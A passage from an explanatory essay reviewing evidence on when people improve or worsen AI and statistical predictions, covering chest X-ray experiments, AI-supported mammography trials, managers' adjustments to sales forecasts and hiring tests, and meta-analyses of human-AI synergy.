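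Some of the harm might come from how the researchers measured error. They used the gap between a radiologist's estimate and 100% if the condition was present, or 0% if it was absent. On this measure, an accurate estimate can score worse than an overconfident one. If 30% of similar patients have a condition, a radiologist who says 30% for each of them has an average gap of 42 points, while one who says 0% has an average gap of 30. But this can't explain why the radiologists' yes-or-no decisions about treatment or follow-up also got worse when CheXpert's estimate was in the middle of the range.

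### Why the predictions didn't help

Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine two pieces of evidence. A radiologist starts with her own estimate of the chance that a patient has the condition, expressed as odds, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. She then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's score, which is how many times more common that score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The more reliable the AI, the further this ratio is from 1 and the more the score should change her estimate.

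The radiologist also has to allow for overlap between her reading and the AI's. If a shadow on the X-ray has already made her suspicious, and the same shadow produced the AI's high score, she learns little from the score. She should therefore use the likelihood ratio for patients whose X-rays look like this one to her, which is usually closer to 1 than the ratio for patients in general.

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' behaviour with the formula

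log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds).

A perfect Bayesian would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. The formula fitted the radiologists best with a ratio that ignored overlap, a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. So they treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect Bayesian would give independent evidence.

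The table shows how this affects two patients if 10% of all patients have the condition and the AI's percentages are right on average. The third row is an assumption about how often such patients have the condition, and the last row comes from the formula.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 20% | 40% |
| AI's estimate | 2% | 30% |
| Correct estimate from both | 6% | 33% |
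| Radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI's | 16% | 50% |

The radiologist adjusts her estimate for patient A in the right direction but not far enough, and adjusts her estimate for patient B in the wrong direction. She raises her estimate for B because the AI's 30% is three times the usual rate and looks like a warning. But her own estimate of 40% already takes the shadow into account. Among patients she puts at 40%, an AI estimate of 30% is mildly reassuring and should lower hers.

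Telling her to trust the AI more would make her estimate more accurate for patient A but less accurate for patient B. If she gave full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own but still ignored the overlap between them, she would estimate 4% for patient A, which is nearly right, and 72% for patient B.

The real cases fit this account. In about 25% of them, the correct change was in the same direction as the change that ignored overlap and at least as large, and the AI predictions reduced the radiologists' error by 9.5 percentage points. In about 22%, the correct change was in the opposite direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. In the remaining 52%, where radiologists risked overshooting, it rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how common the cases were, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

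Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who revises an estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still becomes more accurate. The radiologists lowered their estimates when CheXpert's was close to zero, which is evidence against the explanation that they revise only upwards for fear of being sued for ruling out a disease. Lack of effort also probably doesn't explain the harm, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the scans at Stanford.

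*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the AI works. The distinction matters because experience with a particular AI might correct a misunderstanding of it, and these radiologists were new to CheXpert.

### Differences between radiologists

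About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment became more accurate with the AI on the two main findings. Identifying them in advance would be useful but has proved difficult.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the radiologists on all 15 findings for which CheXpert made predictions. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI's effect ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in the chest and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit. The AI's mistakes mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

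Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on different patients, and found that the expected link between lower skill and greater benefit was too weak to distinguish from chance. Measuring both on the same patients can make weaker radiologists seem to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some scans without the AI will usually do better on the same scans next time, whether or not she has help.

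Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reached a somewhat different conclusion using data on all 227 radiologists. He measured each radiologist's calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI when calibration was equal, as did better-calibrated radiologists when accuracy was equal. This makes sense, because radiologists need to know how often they are wrong to know when to defer to an AI.

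The effects are small in absolute terms. A typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation) in accuracy or confidence went with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain. But the average gain was only about 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%, when Martin scored all 15 findings as yes or no. The result for confidence is also fragile, because it falls just short of statistical significance when each radiologist counts equally.

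Radiologists at work differ even more in how they treat an AI's answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some rejected half of the AI's positive flags and others almost none. Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% of these flags at first and 12% by the second year.

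They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. As with the online consultations in the previous section, we can't tell which from the rate of agreement. Patients' death rates didn't change after the AI was introduced.

### Two large studies of breast screening

The results from breast screening look much better for people working with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored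 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

In a randomized trial of mammography, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

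This is the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, but the difference is between roughly 82 women and 93, which could easily be chance. The trial shows that interval cancers did not become meaningfully more common when most scans had one reader instead of two. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

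The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI scored it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look.

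After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about as many women for further tests with the AI as without it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread and may never do harm. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

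Radiologists in PRAIM decided scan by scan whether to use the AI. The scans they read with it were easier on average, since the AI labelled 59% of them normal, compared with 53% of the others. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read each scan, but a randomised trial like MASAI doesn't depend on such adjustments.

Both studies compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, so they measure augmentation. Neither had a group in which the AI decided alone. MASAI suggests that most scans don't need a second human reader once the AI has scored them, but it can't show whether those scans need a human reader at all.

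### What radiologists add to the AI

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), reports how an AI performs alone. They ran Google's mammography AI on scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed in that time, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%.

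The AI also caught more cancers than the final decision of the human readers and the panel. Kelly and colleagues rate it no worse than that decision at clearing healthy women, but they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, which is generous because the services recalled only 4% of all women.

People and the AI missed different cancers. The AI flagged 91.3% of the 876 cancers that the services had found at screening and missed about 76. It also flagged about 280 of the 1,125 cancers that appeared later, though only slightly more than half of these flags marked the exact spot.

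This suggests that a human reader could add something to the AI, and a simulation supports that. When the AI replaced the second of two human readers, screening found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 8.6 for two people and 9.3 for the AI alone. The human reader seems to have added nearly one cancer per 1,000 women. However, the simulation relies on old scans, and a panel might not have accepted every flag that the AI raised. The AI might also have found the extra cancers without the human reader if its cutoff for flagging scans had been lower.

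PRAIM shows more directly that radiologists using the AI added little on scans it had labelled normal. They read 154,891 such scans and recalled 1,905 of the women screened, of whom 20, or about 1 in 95, had cancer. Of the women they recalled after other scans, about 1 in 6 had cancer. By the break-even rule, recalling the 1,905 women reduced harm only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

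Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI labeled "normal". Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5% lower.

The AI's "normal" label may have made radiologists less watchful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with that label, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. Among scans the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when they could see the label and 0.23 when they couldn't. This is weak evidence, because the difference is based on only 45 cancers and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. The study also didn't count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so these figures leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists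 missed.

Radiologists seem to have been more useful when the AI raised an alert. They saw 2,233 alerts on scans they had judged normal and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Acting on every alert would have sent many more scans to the panel, though nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for actual cancers.

The chest X-ray experiment shows a similar pattern. When CheXpert's estimate was close to zero, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. When the estimate was mid-range, radiologists were more accurate than CheXpert, but they did better without seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists should read only about half of the cases, and most of those without the AI's help.

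## When do managers' adjustments improve business forecasts and hiring?

A company that forecasts next month's sales soon learns how many units it sold, whether or not a manager adjusted the forecast. Researchers therefore don't have to guess at missing outcomes, as they do with jailed defendants, or rely on a panel of experts, as they do with X-rays. Managers also adjust so many forecasts that researchers can compare different kinds of adjustment.

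### Sales forecasts at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, a retailer and three manufacturers of medicines, food and cleaning products. Software predicted each product's sales from its past sales, and staff then changed the predictions they disagreed with. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

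The detailed figures come from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the paper. The study covers nearly 13,000 changes to forecasts. Staff changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers but only about a tenth at the retailer. The researchers measured error as the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast of 600 when 500 units sell has an error of 20%. The means in the table exclude the most extreme 2% of errors.

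| Change | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, after change | Median error, software | Median error, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

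Managers at the manufacturers did much better when they lowered forecasts than when they raised them. Raising a forecast reduced the median error slightly, but a few very bad increases raised the mean error.

Across all the forecasts that these managers changed, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points. If they had made no increases, it would have fallen by about 9 points across all 7,405 forecasts. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) says that a ban on increases would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts that managers lowered.

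Part of the difference between increases and cuts arises because the researchers measured error as a percentage of actual sales. If the software predicts 100 sales and only 50 follow, the error is 100%, but if 200 follow, it is 50%. Managers who cut forecasts that are too high therefore have more error to remove. Cuts still did better, though by a smaller margin, when judged only by whether they moved the forecast in the right direction, which doesn't depend on this measure. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of cuts.

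Larger changes were more reliable. Among the larger half of the manufacturers' changes, 74% of increases and 79% of cuts went in the right direction. Among the smaller half, the figures were 55% and 63%, not much better than chance.

A change in the right direction can also make a forecast less accurate if it is too large. If the software predicts 600 sales and the company makes 700, raising the forecast to anything below 800 improves it, but raising it to 850 makes it less accurate. In general, a change helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as big as it should have been.

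According to Fildes and Goodwin, the retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, which is more than it expected to sell. Their increases therefore look terrible when judged as sales forecasts. The hospital makes a similar adjustment when it lowers its cutoff for flagging patients because it worries more about misses than about false alarms. The staff may have had good reasons for their higher numbers, although they had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

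The retailer's software was also poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the staff's, even where staff improved the forecast by lowering it. At the manufacturers, repeating the previous month's sales gave a mean error of 41.4% on the forecasts that managers lowered, compared with 26.6% for the managers' adjusted forecasts, so those managers were doing more than making up for bad software.

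### Information, tinkering and optimism

Managers sometimes know things that past sales data can't show, such as that a promotion starts next month or a big customer has left. Staff at three of the four companies named promotions as the main reason for their changes to forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because managers risk embarrassment when they make them, and so usually have solid information. They attribute many small changes to tinkering by staff who wanted to show they were doing their job or who saw patterns in random movements.

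The medicine company held 17 meetings a month to review and adjust its forecasts, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told the researchers that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired.

Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed statistical forecasts even though they had no extra information. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making changes while a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

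The bad increases were most likely due to optimism. Managers expected too much from promotions, perhaps because their colleagues in marketing did. The researchers checked whether the managers had only misjudged the timing, with the extra sales arriving a month late. If so, increases that followed a mistaken change should usually have been right, but 43% of those at the manufacturers were also wrong.

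None of the companies kept good records of why managers changed forecasts, so the researchers inferred the reasons from the size and direction of the changes. The changes that helped most went in the same direction as the latest movement in sales, while those in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event behind the change had often already begun to affect sales. If so, some of what looks like managers' private information may have been visible in the sales figures, and better software might have picked up part of it without them.

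Economic forecasters also adjust their models' predictions. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared adjusted forecasts with the same models' unadjusted ones. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

### Averaging instead of overriding

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five business settings. In all five, the combined forecasts were more accurate than either the model's or the manager's alone. On average, they explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, an improvement of 16%. As a rule of thumb, Blattberg and Hoch suggested giving the model and the manager equal weight.

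A company can average the manager's own forecast with the model's, instead of letting her decide when the model is wrong and override it. If the model predicts 100 sales, the manager predicts 140, and actual sales are 125, the model is off by 25 and the manager by 15, but their average of 120 is off by only 5.

As with the combined formulas in the third section, the manager can help even if she is less accurate than the model. Let *m* be the model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error), *h* the manager's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The typical error of the average is then

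½√(*m*² + *h*² + 2*ρmh*).

If the correlation between the manager's errors and the model's is 0.5, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the model's forecast alone as long as her typical error is less than about 1.3 times the model's. If the correlation is 0.8, meaning the two make mostly the same mistakes, her typical error must be less than about 1.1 times the model's.

The managers at the four companies Fildes studied had already seen the software's forecasts, so their own forecasts weren't independent of them. Taking the midpoint between the two then halves the managers' changes, which is useful if they overreact. Suppose managers raise a group of forecasts by 100 units, and sales average 40 units above the software's forecasts. The full increase leaves the forecasts 60 units too high on average, while half of it leaves them only 10 too high.

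Fildes and colleagues tested halving managers' adjustments on roughly the most recent fifth of their data. Where managers at the manufacturers had raised forecasts, halving the increase gave a median error of 18.1%, compared with 21.7% for the managers' forecasts and 21.0% for the software's. Halving the cuts generally didn't help, because managers who lowered forecasts had mostly lowered them too little.

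In *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* (Foresight), Nigel Harvey also recommends averaging the two forecasts rather than combining them by judgment. But averaging doesn't solve the broken-leg problem. If a product's only customer has cancelled, the right forecast is zero, and averaging that with the software's forecast would give half the software's figure.

### Stocking and pricing

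An experiment at a car-parts retailer measured profit instead of accuracy. The retailer's software chose products to remove from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule it. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability, by 5.77% in the published version.

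The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, and its past sales are a poor guide to its future, so the merchants' knowledge of the market probably helped more with these products. Their average gain on a growing product was larger than their average loss on the others, so they lost money overall only because most of the products weren't growing.

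A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This increased profitability by 4.92% on average compared with using the software alone. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage, so the gain probably didn't come from growing products alone.

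In the earlier experiment, merchants overruled the algorithm's decision, whereas here they supplied a forecast that the algorithm used to make the decision. This is closer to Sawyer's idea that experts should provide judgments for a formula to combine. It may be why the merchants helped, but the experiments also tested different decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Pricing software sometimes makes mistakes so obvious that a manager who overrides them is almost certainly right. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions a textbook that one algorithm priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that another priced at £0.01, an error that cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

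For ordinary prices, the value of discretion depends on what the company would do without it. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a company that let its sales staff depart from a central price list. Prices optimised centrally for each local market could have raised profits by up to 27% over what the staff achieved, even though they used only the information behind the original list. (This is an estimate of what the company could have earned, not the result of a trial.)

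### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The reviews in the second section found that formulas predict job performance better than experts do. But a manager who has both a test score and an interview might know when to ignore the score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm turned their answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

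The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half the workers left within about 99 days, and the companies paid for several weeks of training. In the 2017 version by Hoffman and colleagues, workers hired after a company introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

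The 25% measures augmentation. To learn about overrides, the researchers counted exceptions, in which a manager hired one applicant over another with a higher rating. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible given the applicants and jobs. Suppose a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants for five jobs, and hires four greens and one yellow. She hired the yellow ahead of six greens, which makes six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so her exception rate is 12%. The average rate was 22%.

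Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with the hires of other managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. In the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were choosing people who worked faster but left earlier.

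The data don't show who received a job offer. If green applicants decline a manager's offers, she may have to hire yellow ones, and the records will wrongly count those hires as exceptions. This is most likely where other jobs are plentiful, and workers also leave soonest in those places. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for location, time and local unemployment, but couldn't remove it.

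As in the bail studies, missing outcomes complicate the results, because nobody knows how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed. No company hired strictly by the ratings, either. So the study is good evidence that the managers who overrode the test most often did so too much, but it doesn't show that following the test alone would have produced better hires than managers who rarely overrode it.

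### Which adjustments helped

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to reduce accuracy. The direction of an adjustment is therefore a useful clue to its value well beyond the four companies.

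They found only weak evidence that managers made good use of information the software lacked. Managers seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues instead. This casts some doubt on the idea that large cuts to forecasts work mainly because managers have private information. At the manufacturers, the software's mean error was 46.9% on the forecasts managers lowered and 29.1% on those they raised. Managers may have helped mainly by noticing that the software's forecasts were far too high, which doesn't always take inside knowledge.

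Allowing only large changes is a less useful rule than it seems. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the manufacturers' changes in the later data, the mean error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% for cuts. Although many small changes were mistakes, many small cuts moved the forecast in the right direction.

A formula that used earlier data to weight the managers' changes reduced the mean error. When the manufacturers' managers had raised the forecast, the error fell from 42.5% to 32.9%, but the software alone had an error of 32.3%, so by this measure the manufacturers could have ignored the increases. When managers had lowered the forecast, the error fell only from 29.8% to 28.6%, because their cuts were already close to the best adjustment.

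The reason for an adjustment might be a better guide to whether it helps than its size or direction. A company that recorded every reason could find out, for example, whether its managers' forecasts for promotions were usually too high. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

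## How often do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Bail judges mostly made the algorithm's decisions worse, while managers who lowered sales forecasts mostly improved them. To see which result is more typical, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, many in several ways, for a total of 370 comparisons. The AI ranged from simple statistical models to neural networks, and in more than 95% of the arrangements a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

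The researchers tested for synergy by comparing each human-AI pair with whichever partner did better alone. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, pairs beat the better partner in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. They beat the person alone much more often, in 85% of studies according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI.

These counts don't show how large each win or loss was, so the main results are averages of Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Across all 370 comparisons, the average *g* was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss that is unlikely to be due to chance. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that pairs scored 2.3 points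 below the better partner.

| Pairs compared with | All comparisons (370) | AI better alone (249) | Person better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

(Some entries describe the same comparison but differ slightly, because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each row.)

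The last row is the most relevant to whether people lower an algorithm's accuracy. On average, adding a person did not make the AI's results worse and may have improved them (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.62). But this average combines large gains where the AI alone performed worse than the person with clear losses where it performed better. The losses matter more in practice, because few organisations would consider running an AI alone if their staff were better at the job.

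The benefit of combining people and AI over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, as would happen if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the combination with the better of the two.

### Deciding and creating

Pairs did worse than the better partner when they chose between options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons, the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves both coming up with ideas, which people are good at, and routine filling-in, which they can leave to the AI.

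MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, goes further and says that people and AI together often beat either alone on many creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts. In one experiment in the dataset, though, people's own summaries of posts scored 5.8 out of 7 for quality, AI summaries that people edited scored 5.5, and the AI's unedited summaries scored 4.7.

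### What happened with the hotel reviews and the birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use the hotel-review and bird experiments from the first section to explain why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. People working with the AI scored 69% on the reviews, where the AI was better, and 90% on the birds, where people were better. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

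The original experiments make this less clear. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited about 25 online workers for each version of each task. Each worker judged 30 items. Instead of using a real AI, the researchers scripted the "AI" answers so that 22 were right, but told the workers that the AI was 90% accurate. The scripted answers were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of the other 10, which came from two difficult groups. In the review task, the difficult groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

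Some workers saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw a warning on the difficult items about how often the AI got that type wrong. The scores of 69% and 90% appear to belong to the workers who saw the warnings, because they match the gains Cabrera and colleagues report for that group. Without the warnings, workers with the AI did not significantly beat workers without it on either task, and on the woodpeckers they did worse. The synergy on the birds therefore depended on telling people where the AI often failed.

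The warnings could have helped more than they did on the reviews. Every review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some type of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the ordinary reviews and reversed them on the ones with warnings would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). Cabrera and colleagues think workers did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

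On a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time. According to the hypothesis, they should have been good at using the AI too, but having it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. Someone who ignores the AI scores what she would have scored alone. If she is more accurate than the AI, that score already matches the better of the two, and any good advice she does take raises it, but if the AI is more accurate, she falls short by the whole gap between them. People who stick to their own answers, as the kidney specialists and radiologists tended to, will therefore seem to work better with a weak AI than with a strong one.

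In a few experiments, people and AI together did better than the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than the people. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which physical therapists gave a system feedback about features of each patient, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the therapists' feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, a model classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to a person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. Neither experiment had people review answers that the AI had already given.

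### The ceiling on joint accuracy

How much accuracy a person and an algorithm can gain by working together depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. Suppose the algorithm is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the person in 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the algorithm is right. In 100 cases, both will be right in 56, only the algorithm in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6.

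At least one of the two is right in 94 of the 100 cases, so a person who always knew when to trust the algorithm would be 94% accurate. But the two disagree in 38 cases, and tossing a coin to choose between their answers would get 19 of those right on average. With the 56 cases where both are right, that makes 75 correct answers, fewer than the algorithm gets alone.

To beat the algorithm, the person must pick the right side in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. She can do this without overriding it often. If she overrides it 10 times and is right 6 times, she picks the right side in 26 of the 38 and the pair scores 82%. (The 63% is the break-even rule in another form. She passes it whenever more than half of her overrides are right.)

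The more cases a person and an algorithm both get wrong, the lower the best accuracy they can reach together. The table holds the algorithm's accuracy at 80% and the person's at 70%, and varies only the share of cases both get wrong. The last column assumes that when the two disagree, the person chooses the correct answer 75% of the time.

| Both wrong, per 100 cases | Only the person right | Highest possible score | Disagreements she must get right to beat the algorithm | Score if she gets 75% of them right |
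|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | More than 60% | 87.5% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 14 | 94% | More than 63% | 84.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 87% | More than 71% | 81% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% | Cannot beat it | 77.5% |

In the last row, the person is as accurate as in the other rows and as skilled at settling disagreements, but she is wrong in every case where the algorithm is wrong, so every override makes the result worse.

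In most real work, people and machines are likely to make some of the same mistakes, since a blurred scan or an incomplete record makes a case harder for both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that they may also share mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. The way they work together can also lead to shared mistakes. In Everett's trial, for example, the model copied the doctors' diagnoses after seeing them.

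A more accurate algorithm also leaves less room for improvement. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time while the person is still right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the person is right and the algorithm wrong in only 3.5 cases out of 100. To be more accurate than the algorithm, she would have to pick the right answer in more than 89% of their disagreements.

These ceilings apply when the pair has to choose one of the two answers. If a model's forecast is too high and a manager's is too low, the average of the two can still be accurate. On an open-ended task, a pair can also come up with something that neither would have produced alone, which may be one reason pairs did better at creating things than at making decisions.

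### Would people do better if they could learn?

In most of the experiments, people had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers that reported Vaccaro's 106 experiments. In a typical experiment, people completed about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. People were told the right answers in only 10 of the 74 papers.

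Pairs averaged 0.12 above the better partner with feedback and 0.17 below it without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the estimated difference between them, 0.34, has an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. (The estimates come from a statistical method that averages many models, so the difference isn't simply one figure minus the other.)

Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 below the better partner. Pairs given both averaged 0.30 above it, but this average comes from only 24 comparisons, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the explained answers are right.

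This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The result stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of Vaccaro's study characteristics one at a time. In three datasets that recorded every answer, they also found that people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were only when the task gave them useful clues about when to do so.

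Feedback at work is often worse than in these experiments. A bail judge never learns what the people she jailed would have done if released. Even quick and accurate feedback may not be enough, since people who judged MMPI profiles in Goldberg's research received it and still did worse than a simple formula.

### Newer models

The experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis came out before most people had used a chatbot for serious work. Results may have been improving over that period, as average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. A newer meta-analysis doesn't show this trend continuing.

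Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, very few of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. People with AI did somewhat better when each handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

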